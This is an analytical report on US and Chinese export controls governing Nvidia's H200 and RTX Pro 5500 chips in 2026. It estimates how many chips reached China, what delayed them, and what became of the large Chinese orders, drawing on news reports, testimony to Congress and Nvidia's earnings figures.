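| 18 August | NDRC | Allowed individual purchases | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Financial Times, two sources | Final permission, one purchase at a time |

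## How many H200 chips arrived, and where?

About 20,000 H200s had entered mainland China by 18 August 2026, and the total had probably reached 30,000 to 50,000 by early November. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a count. On 17 November Nvidia announced it was no longer shipping the chips it had US licences to sell.

| Date in 2026 | What became known | Where the chips were | Basis |
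|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | No deliveries yet | – | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| 14 July | "Very few" chips shipped | Mainland and Hong Kong together | Testimony to Congress |
| 18 August | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Mainland | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
| 6 November | About 10,000 each for "several" companies | Apparently the mainland | Reuters, one unnamed person |
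| 6 November | About 600,000 in storage | Hong Kong | Reuters, two unnamed people |
| 17 November | $2.4 billion of sales from late July to 25 October; shipments stopped | "China" | Nvidia's earnings call |

### The first shipments

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, gave the first official confirmation of any shipments on 14 July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler called the quantity "trivial" and that his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

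Kessler runs the office that issues the licences, so he should have known roughly how many chips had left. He also had a reason to make the number sound small, because the committee's top Democrat was attacking his department for licensing AI chips to China at all. He gave no figure in public. His department had sent Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications and their status.

He testified only six days after The Information reported Beijing's plan to allow limited purchases. His testimony fits two explanations. Beijing may have let a few chips in before that plan became public, or the first chips may have gone only to Hong Kong, where mainland customs officers could not stop them.

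The numbers became substantial in August, when the Financial Times reported the lots of about 10,000 H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware describes them as the first meaningful movement of the chips into mainland China since Trump allowed their export.

### Did the August chips enter the mainland?

They almost certainly did, although *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* has the first shipments staying in Hong Kong.

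The confusion probably comes from the Financial Times story, which covered both the chips Beijing let in and those it wanted kept outside. Reuters' summary, which Deccan Chronicle carries, reports the small batches in one sentence and the 10,000 chips for each company in the next, but doesn't quite say they are the same chips. Tom's Hardware says explicitly that roughly 10,000 for each company "have entered mainland China".

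Reuters' reporting in November supports this reading. Three people told the agency that China had let in some of the chips in recent months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Only one of them put the number at about 10,000 per company, so the evidence for that figure is weaker than the evidence that chips entered the mainland.

### The Hong Kong requirement

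The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. Beijing wanted a large part of the chips kept off the mainland, and regulators pointed the companies to Hong Kong for those.

This arrangement is generous on paper, but the electricity required would make it hard to use fully. If a company owns 100,000 H200s, brings 10,000 into the mainland and leaves 90,000 in Hong Kong, those 90,000 can draw 63 megawatts at 700 watts each. Powering the rest of the server brings the total to about 115 megawatts before cooling, based on the maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's own eight-chip H200 server. A large data-centre building typically has a few tens of megawatts, so the company would need several in a city where land is scarce and expensive.

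By the same calculation, all 600,000 chips in storage would need 765 megawatts, nearly 8% of Hong Kong's peak electricity demand of roughly 10 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that Hong Kong "can't power them". That may be too strong for a single buyer with a few thousand chips and time to build. But for most of the licensed chips, permission to keep them in Hong Kong meant in practice only that buyers could store them there.

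By comparison, a batch of 10,000 chips needs about 13 megawatts, which a big internet company could easily find in its existing mainland data centres.

### What arrived after August

Some of the other companies in line for chips in August apparently got them. In November, Reuters' source said "several major Chinese internet companies" had about 10,000 chips each. The source didn't name them, but they presumably include ByteDance and Tencent. If "several" means three to five, the total would be 30,000 to 50,000 chips. The figure was about 10,000 per company in both August and November, so there is no sign that any company received a second lot.

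Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had also brought in small quantities of chips unofficially, by indirect routes. The three people did not know or would not say how many.

On 21 October a university's procurement results listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $65,000, or 2.4 times the $27,000 that Chinese companies had reportedly agreed to pay in December. The record does not show how the seller got the cards or whether the seller had delivered them.

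By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times its price a year earlier. EconoTimes notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale, and higher memory prices may explain part of the increase. But the price probably wouldn't have tripled if H200s were arriving in large numbers, so the quote supports the unnamed sources who described the official deliveries as small.

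### What Nvidia's sales figures add

Nvidia's accounts suggest that buyers received more chips than the reports from the mainland imply. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia did not give a number of chips, but at $27,000 each the sum would buy about 89,000 H200s:

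2,400,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 88,900

That is well above 50,000, and a higher price alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Nvidia would have had to charge $48,000 per chip to earn $2.4 billion from 50,000 chips. The $2.4 billion might include sales of other Hopper chips, such as the H20, or sales to buyers that Reuters' source didn't know about.

A large share of the H200 chips were probably delivered to Hong Kong. Nvidia's filings usually group Hong Kong with China, so a chip that ByteDance received in a Hong Kong warehouse would count as a Chinese sale even if it never entered the mainland.

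However, most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cannot be part of these sales. At the same price they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported. Most of them probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, in which case they don't count as deliveries even in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be mostly the same chips.

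If Kessler was right that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by 14 July, nearly the whole stockpile must have arrived in Hong Kong in the next four months. Nvidia or its partners seem to have moved the chips as close to the customers as they could, hoping Beijing would allow them into the mainland.

Although $2.4 billion was a lot for China, the licensed sales there made up only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

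### The end of licensed shipments

In early December, news articles reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. One of them, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), mentions the halt in a 4 December story about a US defence bill, based partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The article doesn't say when sales stopped, and it still calls Jensen Huang Nvidia's chief executive about three weeks after he resigned.

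The news was more than two weeks old. Colette Kress, the finance chief who had taken over from Huang as interim chief executive, told investors on Nvidia's 17 November earnings call that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Bloomberg reported the announcement the next day, and Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

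Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. It is also unclear when the last shipment left. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia "will stop" selling the chips, but Kress used the present tense, so shipments had already ended when she spoke.

Huang had just left, Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and national security on the day of the call. The timing alone cannot show which of these events mattered, if any did. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", which suggests that politics played a part but could refer to either government.

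Kress's remark that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence than the filing Nvidia made the same day. According to the summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter. But NVIDIA (2026) had made the same assumption on 26 August for the quarter that then brought in $2.4 billion from China. Stan (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, that the forecast was still zero even though the chips had started moving. Nvidia evidently leaves China out of its forecasts whenever it is unsure, so a forecast of zero does not mean that nothing will ship.

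Despite the halt, Beijing could still let ByteDance bring any H200s it already owns in Hong Kong into mainland China, which would require no new shipment from Nvidia. There seem to be no reports of this happening between the call and early December.

### How far to trust the figures

Each kind of evidence covers something the others miss. Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable, because the company faces legal penalties for misleading investors, but they give sums of money rather than numbers of chips and do not separate Hong Kong from the mainland. Kessler, an official with access to licence records, testified in public but offered only a few adjectives about the period before mid-July.

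China's customs data don't show how many H200s arrived, because they sort goods by tariff code and the codes that would apply to an H200 also cover many other processors and computer parts. Anyone looking for 10,000 H200s in the monthly totals would have to guess what share of each total they made up.

That leaves unnamed sources as the basis for nearly every chip count and every location. The Financial Times and Reuters reported similar lot sizes nearly three months apart, which supports the figures, although the same people may have spoken to both. The August figure of 20,000 is therefore reasonably reliable as a rough number. The November range of 30,000 to 50,000 is much less reliable because it depends on one person's use of the word "several".

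### Deliveries as a share of what the governments allowed

The 20,000 chips delivered by August were slightly less than 5% of the total that Beijing conditionally approved in January, which reports put at more than 400,000.

The chips that arrived were an even smaller share of what the US had allowed. The reported limit was either 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company, and Washington had cleared about ten companies by May, for a total of about 750,000 to 1 million chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10% of their allowance if the limit was 100,000, or 13% if it was 75,000.

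The table compares three delivery figures with these totals. The last column assumes all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion came from H200s at $27,000 each, and it includes any chips buyers received in Hong Kong.

| Compared with | Chips | Mainland, August (20,000) | Mainland, November (30,000–50,000) | All licensed sales, August–October quarter (about 89,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's January approvals | 400,000 | 5% | 8–13% | 22% |
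| Beijing's July plan, upper figure | 200,000 | 10% | 15–25% | 44% |
| US allowance at 75,000 per company | 750,000 | 2.7% | 4–7% | 12% |
| US allowance at 100,000 per company | 1 million | 2% | 3–5% | 9% |
| Chinese orders in December 2025 | 2 million | 1% | 1.5–2.5% | 4% |

Even by the highest count, buyers received less than a quarter of what Beijing had approved in January. Deliveries made up a larger share of the July plan mainly because that plan was smaller. The US percentages may be slightly too high, because in July Washington cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms to buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips.

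Beijing's limit on mainland chips would have kept the mainland percentages low even if every permitted shipment had arrived on time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also describes this limit.

### How long the chips took

The first conditional approvals came on 28 January. No chips had arrived by mid-May, and only a few had shipped by 14 July. The Financial Times reported the first large deliveries on 18 August, nearly seven months after the approvals. The companies had received those chips "in recent weeks", so the wait was probably closer to six months.

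Counting from Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 adds seven weeks. That starting point is better for measuring how long a buyer who ordered in December waited, while the January date is better for judging how much effect Beijing's approval had.

Shipments were still trivial on 14 July and had stopped by 17 November. Companies approved in January therefore waited at least five and a half months for chips to arrive in substantial numbers, and those larger shipments lasted about four months at most.

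## What held the H200 shipments back?

Beijing held back most of the H200s, but Washington also delayed shipments until about March 2026 because it had allowed sales in principle but issued few licences. Nvidia's payment terms gave buyers another reason to wait. Its supply of chips was not the problem by the summer.

### Trump's permission and the January rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to China if the US government vetted the customers and received 25%, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump added that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, who had responded favourably, but Chinese customs barred the chip five weeks after the announcement.

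Trump chose the fee rate. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees under oath on 2 December 2026 that the president had asked how a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would affect the business. Huang replied that 25% would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

The announcement did not license any chips. BIS still presumed that it would refuse applications to send chips like the H200 to China, and it changed that only on 15 January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500GB/s. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800GB/s, is about a quarter below both ceilings. The exporter also has to meet conditions on supply, testing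 and buyers:

- Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order, or take factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips meant for US users.
- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil.
- The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
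- A buyer that rents out computing power must name its remote users in China and several other countries. It also cannot pass on models trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap alone could have blocked many of December's orders. To send two million H200s to China, Nvidia would have needed to ship four million to American customers first. (The rule counts computing power rather than chips, but for a single model the result is the same.)

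The last condition is awkward for a company like Alibaba, whose cloud business has many customers. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns of compliance burdens and of the risk an exporter takes in certifying that the conditions are met. Much of what Nvidia had to certify depended on information that only its Chinese customers had.

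### How Washington planned to collect its 25%

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the US first, and that detour gives the government a chance to collect its money:

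1. The chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan, and customs charges a 25% import tariff.
2. The laboratory tests a sample and certifies the chips' performance.
3. Nvidia sends them on to the Chinese buyer under its BIS licence.

Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same chip performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

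At the reported price of $27,000, the tariff could be as much as $6,750 a chip, or $2.7 billion on the 400,000 chips Beijing conditionally approved in January. The actual amount depends on the value declared at the border, which could be lower than the sale price. It is also unclear how much of the tariff Nvidia passed on to its customers.

The administration had tried something simpler in 2025, when it expected 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, but Nvidia never paid. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Teter as explaining, "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Teter added that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

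Critics say the H200 tariff is the H20 payment in disguise. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it a workaround for the legal problem Teter had seen with the H20 share, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They were trying to do something illegal." Two other senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, had made the argument in more detail on 12 November. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they called the arrangement an apparently unconstitutional export tax and objected that Trump had used a law against dangerous imports to help a sale to China.

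The obvious defence of the tariff is that it taxes imports, which the Constitution allows. Critics reply that these chips enter the country only to be re-exported, and that the rate matches the cut Trump had announced on the exports. Their reply is fairly strong, but a court that looked mainly at the form of the charge might still uphold it. The dispute probably had little to do with the slow deliveries, since the letter came about three months after the first large batches had arrived.

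### The licences

By 11 May, BIS had issued licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the total requested at 3.4 million chips, so BIS had licensed about a quarter. Some of the rest may have been duplicate requests from buyers who applied through more than one supplier.

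EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", which matches the reports of no deliveries by mid-May. The entries start in December 2025, before the H200 rule existed, perhaps because they include less powerful chips that BIS could already license.

The records also help with a disagreement in earlier reporting about the size of each buyer's allowance, which Reuters put at 75,000 chips and the Financial Times at 100,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, which supports the lower figure.

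Reports also differ on the number of licensed firms, with some putting it at seven and others at about ten. Tencent's total is exactly two full allowances of 75,000 chips, so its subsidiaries may have held their own licences. In that case, a count of corporate groups would be smaller than a count of licensed buyers. Distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn also had licences, so counts could differ depending on whether they include distributors. Ten allowances come to 750,000 chips, and AMD's chips or additional subsidiaries could account for the other 130,000.

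### Nvidia's payment terms and production

In early January Reuters reported that Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full when they ordered, with no option to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers* adds that the terms applied even if Beijing banned the import, although some buyers could offer commercial insurance or collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit for earlier chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*, one source told Reuters that Nvidia was stricter this time because nobody knew whether Beijing would let the shipments in.

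Five days later, Nvidia denied requiring upfront payment, according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Nvidia may have dropped the terms after the story came out, or its salespeople may have asked for stricter terms than the company would defend in public.

If the terms were real, a company that wanted 200,000 chips would have had to pay $5.4 billion and could have lost it all to a customs order. With Beijing's position uncertain, it made sense for buyers to wait. Huang and the buyers were each looking to the other for a sign that Beijing had agreed. Oninvest's *China will approve purchases of Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Huang said in January he expected no official statement from Beijing and would learn of its permission through purchase orders.

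Production limits do not explain much of the delay. December's orders exceeded Nvidia's stock, but the company had enough chips for the first shipments it planned for mid-February. Huang said in January that the supply chain was ramping up, and in March that Nvidia was restarting H200 production. Nvidia must therefore have stopped or cut back production in between, probably because it lacked permission to sell the chips. By August it was holding about 500,000 H200s.

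Nvidia also cited uncertainty over imports, rather than a shortage of chips, when it told investors in May that its forecast left out Chinese H200 sales.

### From January to August, stage by stage

| Period in 2026 | Beijing | Washington | Nvidia | What blocked large shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 January | Told companies to halt orders; barred the chip at customs | Rule not yet in force | Had some stock | Both governments |
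| 15 January to mid-March | Gave conditional approvals with unfinished terms | Still negotiating licence terms; one small licence in February | Had some stock; cut back production | Both governments |
| Mid-March to mid-May | Probably allowed orders but not imports, then told buyers to pull back | Licensed about ten companies | Restarted production | Mainly Beijing |
| Mid-May to 7 July | Had not given final permission | Licences in place | Building up stock | Beijing |
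| 8 July to 18 August | Let in batches of about 10,000 | Licences in place | About 500,000 chips in stock | Beijing, beyond those batches |

Neither government would have let an H200 shipment through in the first two weeks of January. BIS released its rule on 13 January, the same day Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H200 unless necessary. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying China was "rejecting" the chip.

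The next two months provide the strongest evidence that Washington held the shipments back. The rule was in force, but Teter's testimony shows that officials were still working out the licence conditions in early 2026. Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Teter a draft, which he sent to Chinese customers to ask whether they could comply. Teter then combined their edits and presented their position on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Beijing's conditional approvals of 28 January therefore came before most buyers had a licence. Even if those approvals had been final, ByteDance could not have received a large shipment the next day.

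Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026) reports that China had still not received any H200s by 24 February, according to the US Commerce Department's head of export enforcement. In *The H200 Paradox*, a company blog post from that week, Crosley (2026) blames the State Department for blocking 400,000 chips that the Commerce Department had cleared. This is doubtful because the number matches Beijing's January approvals, while Nvidia's first US licence covered only small quantities. The post may have mixed up the two governments' decisions. A dispute between US agencies is still plausible, since they were still discussing the terms.

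From mid-March, Washington quickly became less responsible for the delay. Huang said on 17 March that Nvidia had licences for many customers, and by 11 May the licences covered far more chips than anyone had delivered. Washington may still have contributed to the buyers' retreat that spring through the changes Reuters' source mentioned, but no report explains what those changes were. After that, only Beijing's permission was clearly missing.

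### Was Beijing the main barrier?

The figures are strong evidence that Beijing held the shipments back. Washington had licensed up to 880,000 chips, including AMD's, and Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock in August, but Beijing had let in about 20,000. Deliveries cannot exceed the lowest of these limits, which was Beijing's, at about 4% of Nvidia's stock.

The dates also point to Beijing, though less strongly. Large deliveries were reported on 18 August, 202 days after Beijing's first conditional approvals on 28 January. If Washington had done its part by 17 March, Beijing alone accounts for 154 of those days, about three-quarters. If Washington finished on 11 May, Beijing alone accounts for 99, about half. Beijing's terms were also unfinished earlier in the wait, so faster US licensing would probably not have brought the chips in much sooner.

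American critics of the sales complain that Washington approved them too quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the licences. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks asks why the administration did not carefully vet and reject applications. Two of the licensed companies had empty offices and unknown addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. An agency trying to slow the trade would probably have caught that.

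### Did the US terms put buyers off?

The other explanation is that Washington's conditions made the H200 a bad purchase, so Chinese buyers, or Beijing on their behalf, chose not to buy it. There is some evidence for this. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports Teter's testimony that cloud companies might refuse the terms if they had to screen their smaller customers more closely. Nvidia had reportedly proposed applying some of the screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more, but Teter could not remember the threshold in the final licences.

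The 25% arrangement may have held back shipments more because of the route it required than because of the cost. Every H200 had to pass through the United States, where a laboratory would examine some of them. TrendForce, summarising Reuters, describes fears in Beijing that this extra handling could create security risks. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20, so officials could have objected to the handling even without evidence of tampering.

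But the buyers' behaviour does not suggest that the terms stopped them from buying. They ordered more than two million chips in December, the month Trump announced the 25% charge. They then helped to revise the licence conditions, which they would hardly have done if they didn't want the chips. ByteDance and Tencent took their batches under the US licensing system in the summer, once Beijing let them. By October a university's procurement record listed H200 cards at more than twice the December price, so a 25% charge probably didn't keep the big companies away.

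The monitoring may also have been lighter in practice than the rule suggests. Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to confirm that the authorised customers were using the chips, AsiaOne reports. But Chinese companies could not have known this in advance, and they still had to hand over information about their users to get a licence.

The US terms therefore matter more as a possible influence on Beijing than as a separate barrier. Officials there may have delayed permission partly because they distrusted the route through America. Yet they were already asking companies to halt orders a week before BIS released the rule requiring that route. They also had other reasons to restrict the chip, such as winning more customers for Chinese chipmakers, which dropping the route would not have addressed.

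## What has happened to RTX Pro 5500 orders since the signal?

Chinese companies had ordered more than 10 million RTX Pro 5500s by early December 2026, but there is still no report that Beijing has formally approved a purchase. There is no report of a commercial delivery either, but this is not evidence that Beijing refused the card, because Nvidia has told customers to expect the first deliveries between January and March 2027.

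### From three million cards to ten million

On 20 October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion. It also reported that orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million. Reuters' text, republished in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), attributes each of those figures to two people. Three people said Nvidia had warned that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders.

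Each supply estimate comes from a single source. One person said Nvidia had told its partners they might get only 5 to 10% of the cards they requested. Another said the company could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

In early November, Bloomberg put the orders at about $70 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* treats this as a rise from October's $35 billion, but that figure covered only three companies. Six million cards at $11,400 each would already have cost $68 billion in October, so total orders had probably changed little.

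The next increase looks more real. The Information reported on 2 December that Chinese orders had passed 10 million, according to 정 (2026) in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. That is about four million more than six weeks earlier. At $11,000 a card, the total would be $110 billion, almost as much as Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October.

A new US rule may have caused some of the increase. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, and on 16 November BIS extended its licence requirement to chips for overseas data centres that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. They will need more chips at home if renting abroad becomes harder.

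But the order totals probably exaggerate how many cards the companies would buy. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its request has good reason to ask for a million. After Nvidia's warning, every customer had that incentive. A buyer might also place the same order with several server makers, each of which would pass it on to Nvidia. No report shows that either happened, but the electricity needed makes the 10 million figure hard to take literally. That many cards could draw 6 gigawatts, about 60% of Hong Kong's peak demand, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

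The biggest buyers also seem to be preparing for a shortfall. 정 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will shift part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips. Chinese chips are scarce too. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that his company was limiting sales abroad because it was struggling to meet demand for AI chips in China.

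Weimob, a Chinese provider of commerce and marketing services, has a much smaller and more concrete plan. It intends to buy about 5,000 cards for its own computing cluster, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). The cluster would help merchants make images and short marketing videos, and a subsidiary would rent out the spare capacity.

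At the October price, the cards Weimob requested would cost $57 million. They would fill 625 eight-card servers and draw up to 3 megawatts, which is manageable for one company. If Weimob got 5 to 10% of its request, it would have 250 to 500 cards. At 1%, it would have 50, enough for six servers.

### How many cards could China get?

Published estimates range from tens of thousands of cards to several million, largely because they cover different periods.

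| Made public | Estimate | Number of cards | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | Planned supply for China | 500,000 a quarter | From late December |
| 20 October | 5–10% of requests | 300,000–600,000, if it applies to 6 million orders | Not stated |
| 20 October | Maximum worldwide output | 3 million | 2027 |
| Early November | "Some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of orders | About 60,000 | About four months |
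| 2 December | Planned production | 6 million | One to two years |

The four-month period comes from Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), which has it ending in early 2027. Tom's Hardware gives only "the next few months".

The 1% and 5 to 10% figures can both be right. Delivering 60,000 cards in four months is a rate of 180,000 a year, or 3% of six million. Production of a new card usually speeds up after the first few months, so Nvidia could reach 5% within a year without a dramatic improvement.

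凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026) notes that the 5 to 10% is what Nvidia's partners might receive, not the share each Chinese company will get. ByteDance could get much more than 10% if Nvidia or a server maker gave it priority, and a smaller buyer could get nothing.

If that warning covered all of 2027, it would conflict with the September plan to ship 500,000 cards a quarter. That plan would give China two million cards a year, over three times the warning's upper figure of 600,000. A full-year reading would also mean that China got only 10 to 20% of Nvidia's maximum worldwide output, which seems low for a card in such demand there. But 300,000 to 600,000 cards is close to one quarter's supply under the September plan, so Nvidia may have been telling partners what share of their orders it could fill in the first full quarter.

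Bloomberg's figure is harder to reconcile with the September plan. If Nvidia had started in late December and shipped at a steady rate, it would have supplied about 380,000 cards by early March, when the four months end. Bloomberg's sources expected roughly a sixth of that. Both figures could be correct if commercial deliveries began in late February, because at 500,000 cards a quarter Nvidia would ship 60,000 in under two weeks. If deliveries began in early January, however, Nvidia must have planned a much slower start than the September report suggested.

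The December plan to make six million cards fits October's ceiling of three million a year only if production takes two years. If Nvidia makes them in one year, either it has doubled its capacity or the October source was too pessimistic. Even if every card went to China, six million would fill only 60% of the 10 million ordered. Most buyers therefore face a long wait or a reduced order, whatever Beijing decides.

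### Why can't Nvidia make more?

Rubin, Nvidia's new platform for big data centres, is a more valuable use of the company's capacity at TSMC than the RTX Pro 5500. Two of Reuters' sources expect Nvidia to give Rubin a large share of that capacity from 2027, Stan reports. TSMC declined to comment.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that its Vera Rubin system had shipped. Kress told investors on that day's earnings call that Rubin had brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries. Three million RTX Pro 5500s would bring in $34 billion over all of 2027, so Nvidia would need a strong reason to delay Rubin for the card.

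However, the two products do not compete for exactly the same production lines. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, while the card's GB202 processor uses an older one. TSMC can convert some older equipment to newer processes, but an extra Rubin chip doesn't automatically mean one fewer GB202. Nvidia could also put GB202 processors meant for the RTX 5090 gaming card into the RTX Pro 5500.

That switch would require much more memory. Each RTX Pro 5500 has 84GB, over two and a half times as much as an RTX 5090. Three million of them would need 252 million gigabytes of GDDR7, enough for almost eight million RTX 5090s. Memory is a plausible second limit, especially after the price rises of 2026, but the reports on the card's supply cite TSMC capacity and do not list memory as a cause.

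Offering more money might not get a Chinese company its cards any sooner. According to a summary of the November earnings call, Nvidia's policy is to charge every customer the same price and give priority to those with sites and funding ready. If Nvidia applies this policy to the RTX Pro 5500, companies with empty data-centre space and available power will have an advantage.

### Has Beijing approved the card?

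China had probably not formally approved the RTX Pro 5500 orders by early December. Nobody has reported an approval from the industry ministry, or from the NDRC, which handled individual H200 purchases in the summer. On 22 October, 凤凰网 still treated China's import permission as a separate question from the orders.

Beijing could have given permission privately, so the lack of news doesn't prove that it hasn't. But four people told Reuters about the H200 approvals in January, and reporters have followed the RTX Pro 5500 closely since September. An approval covering millions of cards would have been hard to keep secret for long.

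Buyers also show little sign of regarding Beijing as the immediate obstacle. The people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg attributed the expected shortfall to Nvidia's production. Weimob announced its plan publicly and warned that the results would depend on chip supply, delivery times, deployment and demand. The News International does not list Chinese permission among those risks. A company that expected a ban would be unlikely to publicize its purchase, but this is weak evidence because a plan for 5,000 cards may attract less official attention than an order for a million.

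Some coverage again overstated the facts. 정 writes that Chinese companies have reportedly secured large quantities of Nvidia's desktop cards, but cites only orders and early tests.

### Have any samples arrived?

Those tests are the best hint that some samples have reached China. According to 정, ByteDance and other companies found that they could connect large numbers of RTX Pro 5500s for the initial training of small AI models. If so, at least some cards must have arrived by 2 December. Nvidia had promised early samples for that month.

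However, the companies may have used a different card. *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, the original story by Liu, cites three people with direct knowledge and refers more broadly to Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. The Information filed it under both the RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX Pro 6000, a related card that was already on sale. A test that needs large numbers of cards would be easier to run on the older model than on a handful of early samples. It is therefore unclear whether any RTX Pro 5500 had reached a Chinese buyer, in mainland China or Hong Kong, by early December.

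Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January does not help much either. Wraight (2026) notes in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the forecast excludes China, but 60,000 cards would bring in only about $680 million, far less than the forecast's $3.9 billion margin of error.

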